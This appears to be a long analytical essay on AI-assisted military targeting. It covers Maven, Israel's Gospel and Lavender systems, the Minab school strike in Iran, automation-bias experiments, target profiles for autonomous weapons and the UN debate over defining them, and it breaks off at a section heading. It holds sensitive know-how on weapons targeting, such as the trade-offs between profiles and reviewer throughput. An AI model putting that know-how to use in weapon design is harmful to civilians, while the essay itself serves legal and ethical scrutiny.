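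Bloomberg also reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are more than two years old, and newer versions of Maven probably do better. They are also hard to use because they do not separate missed tanks from tractors mistaken for tanks.

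The argument for the system is that it saves labour. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the same corps, with Maven and about 20 people, could match the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Chatbots may take over some of the ranking. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a repost of another outlet's report, a US defence official described a possible procedure in which staff would give a generative AI system a list of targets, ask it which to strike first and then vet the answer. A chatbot can also give reasons for its ranking, but these may read like a staff officer's reasons without accurately describing how the system produced the ranking, so they may be of limited help to the person vetting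 it.

### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military said on its website in November 2023 that its Habsora ("the Gospel") system extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to an analyst. It said the goal is a complete match between the system's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview published that year that an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the military had previously produced about 50 a year.

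Complete agreement between analysts and software is an awkward goal, because it can occur either when both are right or when the analysts have stopped checking. To distinguish these cases, analysts would have to make their own identifications before seeing the software's recommendations, for at least a sample of targets.

Press reports on Gospel mostly concern buildings, while Lavender reportedly marked people. Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from one investigation, which Yuval Abraham published in April 2024 in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner Local Call. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

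According to these officers, reviewers in the early weeks of the war often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The military had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 10 per cent were wrong. Commanders could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender marked, and more than 100 for some senior militant commanders.

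The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people who may be attacked. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm in each case. It rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

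The two accounts conflict about what Lavender was, but less directly about how people used it, because the military described what its directives require while the officers described what they did. A unit could have been under orders to examine every name independently and still have spent 20 seconds on each. Records of review times and rejections could show which account is closer to the truth, but RUSI notes that little detailed public data exists on whether the checks in recent digital targeting were sufficient.

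There is some independent support for the reported casualty allowance. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed that day but said its forces had followed the law. People set that allowance, and they could have set the same one for a target list made without software.

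However, the allowance for civilian deaths can increase the harm caused by each wrong identification. If 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were wrongly listed, although the sample may not have been representative and the military did not necessarily attack everyone marked. A strike that killed one of those people and 15 neighbours would have killed 16 civilians for no military advantage, while the officer who approved it believed she was weighing 15 civilian deaths against killing a militant.

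### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Within a week, American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, half of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Central Command confirmed it was using a range of AI tools to manage data. In March its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

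The official statements do not specify which strikes relied on which tools. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that the strikes would have been impossible, or almost impossible, to carry out in that way without AI, an inference he drew from their speed and number. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* more cautiously describes the rate of precision strikes as "seemingly enabled" by AI. The planners could also draw on decades of intelligence, so speed alone is weak evidence of how much the software contributed.

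Much more is known about the American missile strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, on the first day of the war. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, gives these figures. Cooper said in May that preliminary findings "correlated" the strike with American forces. The Pentagon describes its inquiry as ongoing and has not released the results, although officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months.

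Bloomberg's investigation, which relies on unnamed officials familiar with the inquiry, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The school's site had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the New Indian Express' summary of that investigation, reports that satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

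The target then went through several reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, whose confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Planners had to assess more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Maven helped them cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's findings. Nobody from the teams that assess risks to civilians had reviewed the site, and Central Command had reportedly cut its own team from ten people to one.

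Some staff at Central Command had apparently expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are accurate, each side thought checking the data was the other's job. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and one person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already found anomalies.

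The available reporting does not establish that software chose the school. The failure closely resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where somebody also had the right information but the reviewers' database did not contain it. The speed may be new, and it left a sceptical analyst less time to look for such information. The belief that a program was already looking for it may also be new.

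A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in one other strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

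The strike on the school in Minab complicates the public argument about whether humans remain "in the loop". *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), an opinion essay in Global Security Review, calls it a misunderstanding to think that AI has removed people from targeting decisions. That seems right for this strike. But *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing that September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. The strike is evidence for their view too.

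### The unreleased American doctrine

On 25 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text is unclassified but unreleased, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters had reviewed the changes, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* is a syndicated copy of their report.

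The passage that attracted attention is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and contrasts them with current "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". An "action" could be sending a drone for a second look at a vehicle or firing a missile, and the quoted words do not specify which of these AI would initiate. Elsewhere, the document states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

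The difference between initiating strikes and monitoring them is greatest when someone is distracted. If the officer in the strait has to order each strike, a lorry she overlooks is not attacked, but if the software starts the strikes and her job is to stop them, the lorry is destroyed.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future, so the two do not contradict each other. The revised doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them.

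British planners have expressed a similar ambition. RUSI quotes slides from a March 2026 industry day for the Digital Targeting Web, a British programme to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The principles on the slides include "automation by default, human by exception" and that legal, ethical and security checks must speed up operations, not constrain them. RUSI's researchers object that checks are extra steps that take time, even when software performs some of them.

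### How many reviewers would 3,000 targets need?

The same researchers mention a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day. They do not estimate how long people would need to review them. If each review took 20 minutes, enough to look at recent imagery and read the main intelligence, 3,000 targets would take 1,000 staff hours, or a day's work for 125 people on eight-hour shifts. At the 20 seconds per target reported for Lavender, the reviews would take about 17 staff hours.

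| Time per target | Staff hours for 3,000 targets | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1,000 | 125 |
| 5 minutes | 250 | 32 |
| 90 seconds | 75 | 10 |
| 20 seconds | just under 17 | 3 |

The work in the last row would take two people a full shift each, plus 20 minutes of overtime, with no breaks. The 90-second figure comes from an essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The essay describes a commander who has 90 seconds to act on recommendations from a system she did not build and cannot fully audit.

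The table assumes one reviewer for each target. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer each needed 20 minutes per target, the top row would require 375 people. The 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps's Maven cell could review 480 targets a day at 20 minutes each if they did nothing else.

Careful review of every candidate may still be practical. For a large armed force 125 people is not many, although finding 125 trained analysts could be difficult. The general also spoke of identifying targets, and no force has to strike everything it identifies. If the missiles and aircraft available allow 300 strikes a day, only those 300 candidates need a full review, and 13 people could provide it. A headquarters that reviews every candidate for 20 seconds has chosen to do so, when it could have ranked the list first and used its reviewers' time on the targets it was about to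 hit.

### Experiments on automation bias

Time to review a target helps only if reviewers use it to question the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested the first kind of error in two experiments with 558 participants, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images with symbols for enemies or allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they decided whether to fire a missile. A robot or an on-screen agent then gave advice, and participants could change their decision. They did not know that the advice was random. When it contradicted them, they reversed their decision in roughly two-thirds of cases,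 and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

The experiment's design favoured deference, because participants were relying on a fleeting memory and could not check the image again. Accepting a second opinion is often sensible when one's own evidence is poor. A targeting officer with time and access to other sources is better placed to judge, but the position of an officer with 20 seconds and a cropped picture is much closer to that of the participants.

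If the reports are right, Minab involved the second kind of error. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this kind of error in 1999 with 80 students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the test events. Students with an aid responded to only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to point them out, even though the instruments showed what was happening. The comparison is imperfect, because students in a laboratory may be less vigilant than officers who know lives depend on them. The study still suggests that a generally reliable warning system can make people worse at spotting what it misses.

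Experience with AI may reduce over-reliance on it, though perhaps not steadily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, which then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A one-day introduction to the software might therefore make military reviewers more likely to over-rely on it. This is a guess, since the participants were members of the public and the study compared people with different backgrounds instead of training them.

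### Do these tools need new rules?

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, wants states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules. In its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot argue that the systems can reproduce biases in their data, encourage mass surveillance and weaken a body of law that depends on people making moral decisions. They want people to have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems, and states to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results. Some states claim the technology could protect civilians. Moyes and Guyot reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh harm that has already occurred.

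Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, and William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, think existing law can govern these tools. The duty to verify a target applies whether a person or a program suggested it. A commander who approves names from software with a known error rate and makes no feasible effort to check them can already breach that duty. The same duty might even require an armed force to use software, if a program could easily detect a playground that tired analysts had missed.

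That last point is a difficulty for a broad ban, but less so for the halt that Article 36 proposes. Some programs propose sites for attack, while others check proposed sites for reasons not to attack them. Bloomberg reported that several targeting experts favour the second kind, such as a program that would automatically compare targets with public sources like Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. States could suspend the first kind and keep the second, although a single platform may do both.

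The stronger part of Article 36's case concerns proof. The law sets no minimum review time and does not require armed forces to publish their records. Even if Schmitt and Boothby are right that a merely formal review is already unlawful, outsiders cannot find out that one took place. This is a good argument for the disclosure Article 36 wants but a weaker one for a halt, because an armed force that hid its review times could also hide its use of the software.

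### Evidence that a review was nominal

A review is nominal if the reviewer would have approved any target. Short review times suggest this but do not prove it. If analysts have spent a week on a target's folder, a final officer may need only 20 seconds to confirm that nobody has reported a change. If a program produced the name that morning, 20 seconds is probably too short to examine anything beyond the program's own summary. An investigator should therefore add up all the human time spent on a target and find out which files people opened.

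Rejection rates are more informative when the investigator also knows the error rate. A headquarters that rejects 1 per cent of recommendations might have excellent software, or its reviewers might be missing most of the errors. If an audit of one day's 3,000 recommendations finds that 300 were wrong, and the reviewers rejected 30, they caught at most a tenth of the errors. The auditors need sources that the software did not use, or they will probably confirm its mistakes.

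An armed force can also test its reviewers by adding known civilian sites, such as schools, to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents any of them from becoming a real target. If the reviewers approve most of these sites, the review is not working. If they reject the planted sites but approve other civilian sites that the software recommended, the planted sites were probably too easy to recognize.

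The review procedure itself may discourage reviewers from rejecting targets. Approval might take one click, while rejection might require a written justification and lead a superior to ask why the daily total has fallen. An investigator should ask whether anyone had the authority to delay a strike so the target could be reviewed again, and what happened to people who used that authority.

These tests might not have exposed the problem at Minab. Several specialists reportedly reviewed the site and believed it was military. Even 20 minutes each would have achieved little if they had all spent it reading the same outdated entry. The Pentagon's inquiry would have to establish whether any of them opened a recent image of the site, and whether reviewers could have found the analyst's observations from 2019.

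## Describing the objects a weapon may strike

An officer who reviews a program's recommendations can reject a lorry that the program has mislabelled as a launcher. If the task force in the strait uses the autonomous weapon instead, nobody checks each match, and the weapon strikes whatever meets its target profile. The people who write and approve the profile therefore have to work out, before the weapon is activated, what other than launchers on that coast would meet it.

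### Specifying a place or a kind of thing

*Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, divides weapons according to what a commander has to specify. With an artillery shell or an ordinary bomb, she specifies a "where and when". She judges that the target will be at a certain place at a certain time and directs the force there. The weapon needs no description of the target, because it can be aimed at anything with a location. With a landmine, some torpedoes or the weapon in the strait, she specifies a "what", and sensor readings determine where and when the force falls. Moyes took the idea partly from remarks Heather Roff made at a UN meeting in 2016.

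A weapon aimed at coordinates can reach them and still hit the wrong object if its users are mistaken about what is there, as happened when bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A weapon that strikes objects matching a description can hit the wrong one even if its users are right about everything in the area, because a lorry with a folded crane, for example, resembles a launcher.

Moyes describes the process as a sequence of sensor, analysis and force. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, a mechanism or program compares the data with the profile, and the weapon applies force if they match and its other settings allow it. No person evaluates the data before force is applied. The process doesn't require a computer, since in a pressure mine a plate is the sensor and a spring provides the analysis. Other existing weapons use the heat and shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship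 or the radar return of a missile. Armed forces value such weapons because they can strike things whose position nobody knows, react faster than people and stay ready for long periods.

### Mines and the gap between profile and intention

A common type of anti-personnel mine explodes when more than 10 kg presses on it, and that weight is its entire target profile. The soldiers who lay it mean to hit enemy soldiers, but a farmer, a cow and a tractor also match the profile. An anti-vehicle mine might require 150 kg, which excludes most people on foot but does not distinguish a tank from a school bus. A person on foot can still sometimes set it off. Moyes cites 2001 research at Loughborough University for the campaign group Landmine Action, which found that a skipping child can easily press down with more than 150 kg.

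Moyes draws two overlapping circles, one for things that match the profile and one for things the user intends to hit. Launchers in the overlap are the successes, while the launcher under netting and the lorry with the crane each fall in only one circle. For some weapons the circles nearly coincide, as with a system that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships. States have already argued over profiles in these terms. In talks on anti-vehicle mines, some worried about sensitive fuses because an anti-vehicle mine that needs too little pressure to set off works much like an anti-personnel mine.

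### A loose and a strict profile in the strait

Suppose planners can choose between a loose profile, which matches 90 per cent of launchers and 0.5 per cent of lorries, and a strict one, which matches 70 per cent of launchers and 0.05 per cent of lorries. The search area holds 5 launchers and 400 lorries. If the weapon's sensors cover every vehicle, the loose profile will match on average 4.5 launchers and 2 lorries per mission, and the strict one 3.5 launchers and 0.2 lorries.

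| | Loose profile | Strict profile |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers that match | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Lorries that match | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of matches that are lorries | 2 out of 6.5, or 31% | 0.2 out of 3.7, or 5% |
| Launchers missed | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that at least one lorry matches | 87% | 18% |

Both error rates for lorries sound tiny, but, as with the detection software, the sheer number of lorries magnifies them.

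The strict profile misses one more launcher on average than the loose one, and that launcher could hit a ship the same evening. Whether this happens depends on the mission's other limits. Suppose the weapon may strike only four times, meets the matching vehicles in random order and hits every time. With the loose profile, it destroys about 2.9 launchers and 1.1 lorries. With the strict one, it destroys about 3.2 launchers and 0.2 lorries. The loose profile does worse on both counts under this limit because more than a quarter of the strikes hit lorries. Without the limit, the planners would have to weigh an extra launcher against almost two extra lorries and their drivers.

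The same profile can be acceptable to use in one place and reckless in another. On a busier coast with 4,000 lorries and the same 5 launchers, 36 per cent of the strict profile's matches would be lorries. In a desert with 40 lorries, 4 per cent of the loose profile's matches would be lorries. A test result therefore means little until someone counts what is in the area, which is one reason to limit where and how long a weapon searches.

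The last row of the table also assumes that each lorry's chance of matching is independent of the others', but real errors tend to cluster. If one haulage firm runs a dozen lorries with the same crane, most or none of them will match. The tests also did not include launcher crews, who will try to change what the sensors detect.

The law sets no maximum share of false matches. The loose profile looks unlawful here under the ICRC's view of indiscriminate attacks, but an 18 per cent chance of hitting a lorry is harder to classify.

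Moyes argues that a commander need not know the sensor values in a profile but must know what will match it, including the things she does not want to hit. Testers who try a profile only on armoured vehicles cannot tell her what else will match. If machine learning produced the profile, they may not know which civilian vehicles to try, because a vehicle can match the profile without looking like a launcher to a person. Testing on a wide range of ordinary traffic would probably help her more than an explanation of how the software works, but it would not show whether vehicles the testers left out also match.

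### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Early on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

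The British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in May 2004. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a missile that homes in on radars, because of how the aircraft was flying. The criteria for this class were generic, covering many types of missile in use around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The system also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the Patriot crew lacked the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

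The crew launched the missile themselves, so the weapon had human approval. But they did not catch the false match, and nearly all the evidence they had in that minute came from the system that had produced it. US Central Command's investigation of the second case found that the Patriot system had misidentified the F/A-18 as an Iraqi ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, and had also hit two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the loss rate was 0.005 per cent, a tenth of the strict profile's rate for lorries, although many of those sorties went nowhere near a battery. But the two aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 targets. The panel explained that Patriot units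 had so many chances to observe friendly aircraft that even very unlikely failures could cause such deaths. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and called for more operator involvement.

Narrower criteria would also have carried a risk here, because a battery that holds its fire against a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and the people beside it.

### What a profile leaves out

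A target profile describes only physical features, but an object's legal status often depends on other facts, such as which side is using it. Even a profile that matched every launcher and no lorry might not distinguish one side's launchers from the other's. Russia and Ukraine, for instance, both use Soviet-designed tanks and rocket launchers.

Status is hardest to read from a person's appearance. In *Targeting people*, a November 2019 policy note for Article 36, Maya Brehm argues that sensors and algorithms are poorly suited to categories such as hors de combat, which covers fighters who are surrendering, wounded or otherwise out of the fight. A wounded man lying beside his rifle may have the same outline as a sniper. Raised hands might be a surrender or an attempt to lift netting, and an unconscious soldier gives no signal. A civilian who carries missiles to a launcher may be attacked only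 during the run, but he looks the same afterwards. Brehm adds that detecting a firearm would not settle someone's status, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures and location.

Dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and armed forces, raise a similar problem. Suppose army convoys start using a coastal bridge on Monday and stop for good on Thursday. The bridge may be a military objective for those few days, but its shape, heat and radar return stay the same all week. Likewise, a power station that supplies the missile command looks much like one that supplies only homes. Intelligence staff can tell the difference by finding out who uses the object. But once they have identified a specific bridge or power station, they can attack it by its location, without a target profile.

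In a working paper for the expert group's final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, whose design is closely tied to their function. This would rule out target profiles of bridges and cargo lorries, but it would not resolve every case. A launcher that its army has stripped for parts may still match a profile even though destroying it offers no military advantage, and the crew of a working launcher may be trying to surrender.

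### Profiles of things to spare

Designers could add a profile of things that the weapon should not strike. The weapon would then attack a vehicle with the outline of a launcher unless it also detected, for example, a red crescent nearby. Moyes objects that the law presumes things to be civilian without evidence to the contrary, whereas this method protects only what carries a recognisable sign. Many ambulances are ordinary vans, and mud can cover a red crescent. He also fears that commanders would use force in places they know less about, assuming the weapon would respond correctly to whatever it found there. He is less worried about a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, provided the crew supervise it as closely as they would without this feature.

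One rule he suggests is that people should assess an attack as if the weapon could not recognise and avoid civilians. The rule would still let them install that safeguard, though it seems strict to give a well-tested one no weight in the assessment. A profile that only withholds force does harm mainly when people rely on it to justify a mission they would otherwise have cancelled.

### Should states ban profiles of people?

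A profile can also represent a human being, for example by outline, movement or body heat. Moyes and Brehm both argue for prohibiting such profiles. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants them prohibited. The UN human rights office has warned that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of them. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the ICRC repeated its call for a ban in November 2026, after a conference that gave states two more years to work on an instrument.

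Part of the case concerns mistakes. Brehm compares such weapons with "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of men whose identities they did not know but whose behaviour fitted a pattern. Critics argued that merely being a man of fighting age counted against someone under these patterns. People were involved in each of those strikes, whereas an autonomous weapon would apply its patterns without human involvement. Moyes warns that machine learning could build a similar bias into a profile without anyone intending it.

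The moral objection would apply even if the weapon never struck the wrong person. On this view, killing someone because sensor data fit a pattern treats a human being as an object. Brehm points out that people who decide to attack can also decide not to, even when the target is lawful. A soldier might spare an enemy who is washing in a stream, but a weapon following a profile written the week before cannot make that choice. Brehm also doubts that anyone could give the family of a man killed by such a weapon an adequate reason for his death.

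Defenders of such weapons can reply that an army could clear civilians from the area first. If two armies face each other across a fenced strip that civilians cannot enter, almost anyone in the strip is a combatant. Moyes accepts that existing law might permit a weapon that targets people in such a place, but notes that clearing it does not protect a soldier lying wounded there. Brehm adds that anyone who strayed into the strip might in practice have to show that he was not a target, although the law puts that burden on the attacker.

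Another reply is that better software will eventually recognise surrender and injury. Brehm rejects this because it treats moral and legal judgement as a kind of calculation. Her argument is less effective against the narrower claim that software might one day recognise raised hands at least as reliably as an exhausted 19-year-old soldier. Nobody should rely on that claim until someone demonstrates it, and doing so would not answer the moral objection.

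The moral objection also applies to artillery, which few people want to ban, because a battery that shells a trench kills people whom nobody has considered individually. Supporters of the ban could answer that the gunners at least had evidence about that trench at that hour, while the user of an autonomous weapon relies on a forecast that whoever matches the target profile will be an enemy. This difference in evidence is real, but it seems to be one of degree, which fits awkwardly with an argument about human dignity.

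States have banned or restricted other weapons because of their use against people, including exploding bullets, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. A German army paper of October 2019 favoured a ban on "lethal" autonomous weapons intended primarily for use against people. The ban would not cover weapons aimed at objects or weapons with several purposes. Brehm considers this too narrow, and the strait case supports her. A ban on profiles of people would not save the driver of a lorry that matched at 14:20, because the weapon would be using a profile of a vehicle.

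### Profiles that change after activation

The officer's expectation that 5 per cent of matches will be lorries holds only for the profile the testers examined. Suppose the weapon's software adjusts the profile during the mission. At 13:10 the weapon destroys a launcher parked beside a water tanker, and the software starts to treat tankers as a sign of launchers. By 14:20 a tanker on its own may be enough for a match, and nobody knows the new error rate.

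Moyes suggests prohibiting profiles that develop or change in use, because the officer would have made her legal judgement about a different profile. Reviewing the weapon beforehand would not solve this. States party to Additional Protocol I must check whether new weapons are lawful, but the reviewers could approve only the software's capacity to change the profile, not the resulting profile. Moyes does not object to new profiles between missions if reviewers have approved them and the commander understands them.

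Enemy crews who discover that a weapon relies on a launcher's outline will alter the outline. That is a reason to revise and retest the target profile overnight, but it hardly justifies changing the profile during a two-hour mission. The argument for changing it mid-mission is stronger for a weapon that spends months under water without contact, though the officer's original judgement would also be much older by then.

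The expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asked states to ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Target profiles are presumably among these parameters. The word "significantly" is open to interpretation, since a small change in a threshold could double the number of lorries that match the profile.

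### Three ways to divide the work of selection

Sari sets out three ways in which people and an autonomous system could share the job of selecting targets. In the most ambitious, the machine runs the whole process. The officer in the strait would tell it to stop the missile fire, and it would choose between launchers, radars and the quarry, check the intelligence and the law, and strike. Sari considers this unrealistic at present, because a deployed weapon lacks the necessary computing power, access to intelligence and ability to judge sources. People most often cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone as an example of such a system. A UN panel reported that forces in Libya used it against retreating fighters in March 2020 and described a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari notes that, even if the report is accurate, it does not establish that the drone developed and validated its own targets.

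At the other extreme, people choose the individual target and the weapon only has to reach it. A satellite-guided bomb flies to coordinates. An anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar follows that radar's signal to improve its aim, but does not select between targets.

Between these extremes, people choose a category and the weapon finds its members. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles a predefined area, searching for radar signals. It compares them with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a radar that matches, with no further human confirmation. The weapon in the strait works in the same way. A radar signal is a fairly good basis for a profile because few civilian objects produce the same one, but it does not show whether the radar stands in a field or on the roof of a block of flats.

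The same weapon can select its target in one use and not in another, depending on what people decided before launch. An anti-radiation missile fired at one known radar does not select a target, but the identical missile works much like a Harpy if it may home in on any radar of a certain type within a search area. A definition that lists types of equipment would miss this difference.

### The dispute over "identify, select and engage"

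States have argued about this line since the UN talks began in 2014, largely through the choice of verbs in the definition. The law of armed conflict applies to a weapon whatever the definition says, but the definition would determine which weapons any new rules cover. Each verb added with "and" adds a condition, which tends to narrow the definition. Sari traces the changes in wording.

| Date | Functions named |
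|---|---|
| 2014, ICRC | Acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking |
| 2015, ICRC | Selecting and attacking, with detecting and identifying as parts of selecting |
| 2019, agreed conclusion | Identification, selection *or* engagement |
| August 2024, draft | Identify, select *and* engage, or support these tasks |
| November 2024, draft | Identify and/or select, and engage |
| May 2025, draft | Select and engage |
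| December 2025 and June 2026, drafts | Identify, select and engage |

The chair removed "identify" in May 2025, reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter wording because it left fewer loopholes. Others regarded identification as a separate phase of targeting and worried that the definition might now cover weapons outside the group's remit. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report for the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, records that delegations discussed new wording from the ICRC on the last day of the September 2025 session. The proposal restored "identify" and defined it as scanning an environment and matching what is there against a profile. The December draft kept "identify" but dropped its definition.

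The verb "identify" is ambiguous unless it is defined, and Sari finds at least five uses of it in the debate. Saying that the weapon "identified" the vehicle at 14:20 could mean that the weapon's sensors detected something, that the vehicle matched the launcher profile, that it was one particular launcher people had chosen earlier, or that it was legally a military objective. Sometimes the word refers instead to planners drawing up the profile long before the mission.

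This last use could have let a manufacturer argue that people identify the Harpy's targets when they load its library of signatures, so the Harpy does not identify targets and is not an autonomous weapon. Sub-paragraph 1A of the draft rules out that argument. The December 2025 version kept a weapon within the definition even if an operator set the parameters of its targets. The June 2026 version keeps that principle but excludes a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" that it will engage.

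The exclusion is reasonable for a missile fired at one known radar, but the word "group" is more of a problem. The officer in the strait could name "the five launchers of the coastal battery" as her group without knowing where any of them is, then send the same weapon on the same search. Her state could then claim that it had not used an autonomous weapon.

Delegates returned to this at the group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the text of 1A had become paragraph 25(a), and the chair suggested the phrase "specific group of targets". An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) records that Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred the ICRC's alternative, "group of specific targets". Bangladesh explained that the chair's phrase could let a system pick individual targets from a broader category, while the alternative makes clear that a human has determined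 each one. South Korea was content with the chair's text if delegations agreed on its meaning. Under the ICRC's wording, the officer would find it hard to claim the exclusion for launchers she had never located.

The chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript. Italy's disarmament mission (2026) described the outcome as an agreement among the convention's 128 parties on the basic elements for defining these weapons. Before the adoption, Turkey said that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a further United Nations transcript. The adopted report is the source to use for the exclusion's wording, because the June text and the phrases proposed that week were only drafts.

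Sari thinks the debate has focused too much on the words that join the verbs and too little on how tasks are divided between people and the weapon, which is the same under every draft for the weapon in the strait.

Ireland and Brazil objected to the exclusion for a different reason, which better wording for "group" would not address. An officer may have good information about particular launchers at noon, but the longer the weapon searches and the further it travels, the less the officer can tell from that information what it will strike. As Panama described it, Brazil's proposal would have the text refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack, so a weapon still searching at midnight would not automatically fall outside the definition just because its targets were chosen at noon.

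## Limiting the area, time and number of strikes in a mission

Neither of the target profiles in the strait example excludes every lorry. But the officer who activates the weapon can limit where and for how long it searches, how many times it may strike and which places it must avoid, and she can arrange a way to stop it. Such limits can protect lorry drivers as effectively as a better profile would, though most also let some launchers escape.

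### Where the weapon may search

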